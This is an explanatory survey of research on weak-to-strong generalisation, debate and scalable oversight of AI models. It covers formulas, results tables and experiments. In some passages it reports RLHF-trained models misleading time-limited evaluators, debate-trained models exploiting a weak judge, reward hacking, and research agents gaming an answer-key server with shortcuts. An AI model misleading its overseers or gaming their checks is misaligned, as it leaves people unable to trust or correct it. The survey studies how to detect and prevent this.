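A robot can outdo the person correcting it partly because it also gets evidence from the task itself, such as whether a peg goes into a hole. A chatbot trained only on people's judgements has no such evidence. It can still surpass its overseers if judging an answer is easier than writing one, if the overseers' errors average out, or if it has already learned what they are trying to teach, but none of these conditions is guaranteed to hold.

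People can often judge what they couldn't do themselves, such as the simulated backflip. This advantage disappears when checking the work is as hard as doing it. A manager who can't program can tell whether a button works, but not whether the code behind it has a security hole. The evaluators who had ten minutes to check a program were in a similar position, and RLHF-trained models misled them.

Averaging reduces independent errors, such as random label flips. If 11 people each answer correctly 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time, so a learner fitted to all their labels can be more accurate than any one person. But averaging can't remove a misconception that they all share.

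A capable learner may also have the right concept before training starts. A language model that has read millions of film reviews needs labels only to find out that the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A few wrong labels then do little harm, because no other simple concept fits the rest as well. In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) prove that a strong model can surpass a weak source of feedback in this way. This fails if the learner doesn't have the concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the poem that counted as better was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method that uses no human labels did no better than chance, because a model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with whether it mentions the sun.

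### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether flawed labels are enough to bring out what a capable model already knows. A small model stood in for human overseers, and a large one for a future system that people can't supervise well. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
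2. Train the large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the highest accuracy one could hope for (the ceiling).

If the student beats the small model that supervised it, the team calls this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

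Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 84% and the student reaches 72%. The student has recovered 12 of the 24 points, or 50% of the gap, but still gets 28% of the questions wrong.

The team used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | What the models predict | Gap recovered |
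|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answers to two-way questions, for example about ethics or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size |
| ChatGPT comparisons | Which of two answers a person preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

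The last task, reward modelling, matters most for RLHF and had the worst results. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF may work poorly for systems more capable than people unless someone improves it. They don't settle why reward modelling did so badly. Perhaps people's preferences between chatbot answers are partly something a student can't know in advance, like the rule about the sun.

Simple changes helped on some tasks. One was a *confidence loss*, which reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method relies on the student's concept being right. On the sun poems, it would reinforce the student's ordinary taste in poetry even when correct labels contradict it.

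The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of questions. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often started to fall before it had seen every example once.

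Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human overseers. Their students had learned from human text, not from the output of small models, so a small model's mistakes may have been hard to imitate. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and could learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included, instead of the best answer they can produce.

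### When disagreement is an improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the student's improvement to how far it ends up from the labels it trained on. They call this distance the *misfit*. If every error is an average squared difference, then under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

For example, suppose there are three equally common inputs, x = −1, 0 and 1, whose true values are 2x. The teacher labels them 3x + 1, and the student can only learn rules that multiply x by a fixed number. The rule closest to the teacher's labels is 3x.

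| Input | True value | Teacher's label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The teacher's error is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 1.67 and the misfit is (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1. The student's error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student dropped the teacher's constant error of 1 because it could not express it, but copied the multiplier of 3, which it could express.

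The proof treats each rule as a point in space, and the squared difference between two rules as the squared distance between their points. Training takes the student to the learnable rule nearest the teacher. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth must meet at 90 degrees or more. Otherwise, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the inequality.

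That argument requires that the student can learn the true rule, that any mixture of two learnable rules is also learnable, and that the student finds the best possible fit to unlimited weak labels. The second condition holds if training adjusts only a network's last layer. Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version of the result for limited data and for a student that can only come close to the truth. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. If mixtures aren't learnable, they average several student models, which adds an error that shrinks as the number of models grows.

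According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other theories attribute the improvement to the student's greater capacity, to stronger penalties on complicated rules, or to ending training before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors.

In simulations, the student's improvement over its teacher almost exactly equaled the misfit. The match was looser on real data about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For the best student, subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error gave 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07.

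We can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the student is better than its teacher. Suppose the true values in the example were 3x + 1, so that the teacher was right. The labels, the student and the misfit of 1 would be the same, but the student would be worse than its teacher by 1. Charikar and colleagues observed a student doing worse than its teacher when they swapped the two models' roles. It also happened without a swap when pretraining data were scarce, because the larger network had then learned a worse representation of the data than the smaller one.

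### Small models as labellers

Burns and colleagues measured how accurately students predicted preferences, but didn't train a chatbot with the resulting reward models. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained chatbots directly on a weak model's labels. They trained OPT-125M, a very small language model, to predict people's choices using half of about 100,000 human comparisons, and had it label the other half. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train larger models on either its labels or the original human ones.

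A separate reward model scored the results. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 6.91 when trained on the small model's labels and 6.69 when trained on human labels, and smaller students showed a similar difference. When GPT-4 compared chatbots trained on the two sets of labels on 100 prompts, each won about half the time. Using a larger model as the labeller made little difference.

The small model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. When the model and the labels disagreed, the separate reward model scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time, so many of the human labels may have been mistakes. Fitting one model to tens of thousands of labels probably averaged out some of those mistakes.

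Better labels can't be the whole explanation, however. The same reward model scored the answers people chose an average of 1.52 higher than the ones they rejected, compared with 1.23 for the small model's choices. The human labels were therefore slightly better, but the chatbots trained on them scored slightly worse. The final score also seems insensitive to label quality. Training only on pairs where the small model contradicted people still raised a student's score from about 2.2 to 4.0. This may be because the student first learned to imitate the chosen answers, and even the worse answer in a pair may have been better than what it wrote before.

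These results suggest that a small model can replace some human labelling on tasks that people can judge. They don't test whether a chatbot can surpass its overseers on tasks that people judge badly.

### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied training with unreliable demonstrations and comparisons. They had a small model produce both, on tasks in school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Larger models that imitated the small model's demonstrations did better than the small model, but much worse than when they imitated correct ones.

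DPO on the small model's comparisons then added little or nothing. With a weak KL penalty, the policy overoptimised the faulty comparisons, and with a strong one it stayed too close to a base policy that had learned the demonstrator's mistakes.

The team's alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a model on each half.
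2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the overseer to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the total per round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised demonstrations, and repeat.

An overseer can improve the data without being very accurate. Suppose the demonstrations and the new answers are each correct 40% of the time, independently, and the overseer picks the correct answer 60% of the time when only one is correct. Both answers are correct in 16% of pairs and exactly one is correct in 48%, so if the overseer chooses from every pair, 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 45% of the chosen answers are correct. Ye and colleagues argue that the data improve as long as the overseer is right more than half the time, but this also depends on how accurate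 the new answers are. If the demonstrations were 60% correct and the new answers only 20%, the same overseer would reduce accuracy from 60% to 46%.

Refinement beat DPO in all four simulated set-ups. Replacing demonstrations without asking the overseer made the models worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful.

The team then repeated the experiment with people, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. One participant, asked to explain a "random forest", described an unmapped forest, and another replaced this answer with a model's explanation of the machine-learning method. Refinement again did better than DPO. The results looked most like the simulations with poor demonstrations but accurate comparisons, which suggests that people in a hurry judged answers better than they wrote them.

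Participants accepted fewer of the models' answers in the second round. The answers may have become harder to judge, or may no longer have been clearly better than the demonstrations they would replace. The study tested only DPO, so it doesn't show that refinement beats RLHF with a separate reward model.

### Helping the overseer judge

Developers can also try to improve the judgements themselves. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic.

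| Judges and help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly improved judges' accuracy, but individual judges still did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy started below 50% because the researchers chose topics and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief. A single adviser, which the team uses as a model of ordinary RLHF, made no significant difference.

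Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate than smaller ones, as one would expect if the judges make similar errors. In panels of copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how help from a critic changes the errors in a reward. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed its rate of rejecting correct ones. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

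The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on a critic, though five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

They didn't train a policy on the verdicts, and training can teach a policy to exploit even an assisted judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debate training with a weak AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback.

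### Tasks that nobody can check

These experiments measure success against known answers or a trusted judge, but their purpose is to find ways of supervising work that nobody can check. Methods that succeed in the experiments may fail on such work.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. Two researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a chat preference task. The agents recovered 97% in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. But when the team used one of the top methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on real preference data, the model improved by only 0.5 points, which could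 have been chance.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. The search therefore depended on an answer key, which wouldn't exist for tasks beyond human judgement. Some agents also found shortcuts, such as always choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem. The team could detect and disqualify these shortcuts, but this may be harder when nobody knows what a correct solution looks like.

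Burns and colleagues also note that their student models had probably seen people answer similar questions in the pretraining text, which makes the right concept easier to bring out. Knowledge that people haven't written down may be harder to bring out. To partly address this, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. The student became much more accurate than AlexNet, so a model can generalise beyond weak labels without having seen human ones first.

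A more direct test uses tasks where models are better than people and the correct answers are known. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes one such task, guessing the gender of a blog's author. Prompting a model with people's unreliable labels failed to bring out its full ability. Such tasks can show whether a method exceeds the limits of human judgement, but they are narrower than judging a research plan or a large program.

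Even tests with known answers can be too easy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examined methods that either do without reliable labels or learn from easy examples before moving to hard ones. All did worse when the data contained a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped only partly. The paper warns that failures in real use could go unnoticed without correct labels to reveal them.

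The objection applies more to successes than to failures. If a method can't recover good judgements when the answers are known, there is no reason to trust it when they aren't, so the poor results on reward modelling are informative. AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* also notes that these methods often fail to provide a useful signal for reward models, and asks for ones that work on long or hard-to-supervise tasks.

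Success on one task is better evidence that a method will work on another if the tasks are alike in the ways that made the method work. On the new task, the student must already have the right concept, and the overseer's mistakes must be harder to learn than the truth. Developers could test this by having experts take days to check a small sample of the student's work, especially where it disagrees with its overseer. If even the experts can't settle those cases, developers can't tell whether the student has corrected the overseer or made a new mistake, because both would produce the same mismatch with the overseer.
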